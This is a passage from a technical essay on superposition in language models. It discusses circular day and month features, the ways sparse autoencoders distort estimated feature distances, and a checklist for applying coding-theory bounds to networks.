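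Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days correctly and 125 of 144 about months. They then moved the model's representation of the starting day or month to another point on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did, so the circle held nearly all the information the model used for this task. GPT-2 answered only 8 of the 49 day questions correctly, so we have no comparable evidence that it uses its circles.

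If we treat the seven days as seven separate features, our earlier calculations give misleading results. When the days are evenly spaced around a circle, the inner product is 0.62 between neighbouring directions and −0.90 between directions three days apart. The coherence of the whole codebook is then at least 0.90, so the coherence test guarantees only one active feature, however well separated the other 9,993 directions are.

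Engels and colleagues propose a version of superposition that avoids this problem by giving each feature a subspace, such as a line or a plane. The overlap between two features is the largest inner product between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. Two random planes in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.06, roughly twice as much as two random directions, so interference between features is manageable. The overlaps between days no longer count as interference.

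For phrases such as "very early on Monday", Mistral 7B's activations moved towards Sunday on the circle, and for "very late on Monday" they moved towards Tuesday. Rounding them to the nearest day would discard the time of day, so the days don't form a list of codewords within the plane.

A circle doesn't prove that a feature is two-dimensional. In Prieto and colleagues' work, the months formed a circle even though each month was a separate on-or-off feature, because the arrangement followed the months' correlations in the text. They suggest checking whether a shape matches how often the features occur together. Engels and colleagues found only a few irreducible features that they could interpret, so it is unclear how common such features are.

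### Distances that describe the estimator

For most language models we don't know W, so we have to estimate the feature directions, often with a sparse autoencoder. Any distance we calculate may then reflect the autoencoder more than the model.

An autoencoder can cover a circle with many nearly parallel directions, each active on a short arc. If it spaces N directions evenly, neighbours are 2 sin(π/N) apart. The decoding radius is half that distance, which is 0.38 for 8 directions, 0.13 for 24 and 0.013 for 240, although the feature hasn't changed. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) found that autoencoders trained on points from a circle do add directions in this way. In one of the paper's simulations, one common feature of this kind absorbed so much capacity that an autoencoder with 100 million directions found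 only 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues don't know whether autoencoders spread a feature over many directions in practice. When their artificial features varied in strength as well as position, the autoencoders soon stopped adding directions. Even if an autoencoder does spread a feature out, we may be able to regroup the directions, but *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) points out that nobody knows the groups in advance.

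The penalty that keeps an autoencoder's activity sparse can create overlap where the model has none. Shi and colleagues give an example with two perpendicular directions, w_1 and w_2, where feature 2 (say, "dog") is active only when feature 1 ("animal") is. The autoencoder can use w_1 for animals that aren't dogs and w_1 + w_2 for dogs. It still rebuilds every activation perfectly, with one active direction for a dog instead of two. After rescaling to unit length, its two directions have an overlap of 0.71 instead of zero, and the estimated decoding radius is 0.38 instead of 0.71.

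*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found a related error in autoencoders with too few directions active at a time. These autoencoders mixed correlated features even when the true directions were perpendicular, and the sign of the correlation determined the sign of the mixing. A network that uses helpful interference would also give correlated features overlapping directions, so we can't tell from the overlap alone whether the network or the autoencoder produced it.

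Repeating the training helps only if we compare the results precisely enough. Shi and colleagues describe two autoencoders trained from different starting points. For 94% of the directions in one, the other had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two unit vectors with a similarity of 0.7 are 0.77 apart, which is more than our random codebook's decoding radius of 0.64. That level of agreement may be enough to recognise a feature, but not to calculate its distance from its neighbours.

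Comparisons between layers have a similar problem. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) examined 844 autoencoders from all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models and related differences in their errors to the dimension and curvature of the surface on which the activations lie. Two layers could therefore seem to have different codebooks only because one is harder for an autoencoder to approximate. Changing the coding model doesn't fix these errors, because they arise before the coding calculations begin.

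### Why an approximate model can still be useful

Many of the coding model's results need fewer assumptions than its typical-case error rates do. The guarantee given by (2k − 1)μ < 1 holds for on-or-off features however strongly they are correlated. Adler and Shavit's limit on how many functions a layer can compute doesn't depend on the noise. A network may also violate an assumption only slightly, and shuffling the features between inputs shows how large the violation is.

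The model has also made predictions that could have failed. If feature directions are spread roughly evenly, their average squared overlap is 1/d, where d is the width, so the part of the loss that comes from interference should halve when the width doubles. Shi and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues tested this on publicly available language models and found that the loss fell in proportion to 1/d^α, with α = 0.91 ± 0.04. Doubling the width therefore reduced the loss to about 53% of its previous value, instead of 50%. The theory also predicts a different exponent when feature frequencies fall off steeply enough. However, a matching exponent doesn't show that interference causes the loss, and Shi and colleagues say the mechanism still needs to be established.

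The preference for pure directions in language models was another such prediction, although it may have other explanations. The reply is therefore strongest for limits that hold regardless of the features' statistics, and for predictions that researchers test directly. It is weaker for error rates calculated only from n, d and k.

### Checks before using a coding bound

1. Write down what counts as a codeword, what counts as noise and which decoder the bound assumes. Check that the network's readout is no more limited than that decoder.
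2. Put the network's own n, d and k into the full formula, not just the growth rate for very large networks.
3. Measure errors on real inputs and again after shuffling each feature's values between inputs. If the results differ, don't use a bound that assumes independent features.
4. Compare each feature's reading when it is active alone with its reading in real inputs, to find out whether other features are helping.
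5. Plot the readings of active features. If they don't gather around a few values, apply the bound only to which features are active, not to their values.
6. Report errors separately for rare and common features, and look for features that the network has dropped.
7. Look for groups of strongly overlapping directions that may belong to one feature, and measure the overlap between whole groups.
8. Recalculate the distances with autoencoders of different sizes, sparsity levels and starting points. Test the same method on artificial activations with known directions and realistic correlations.
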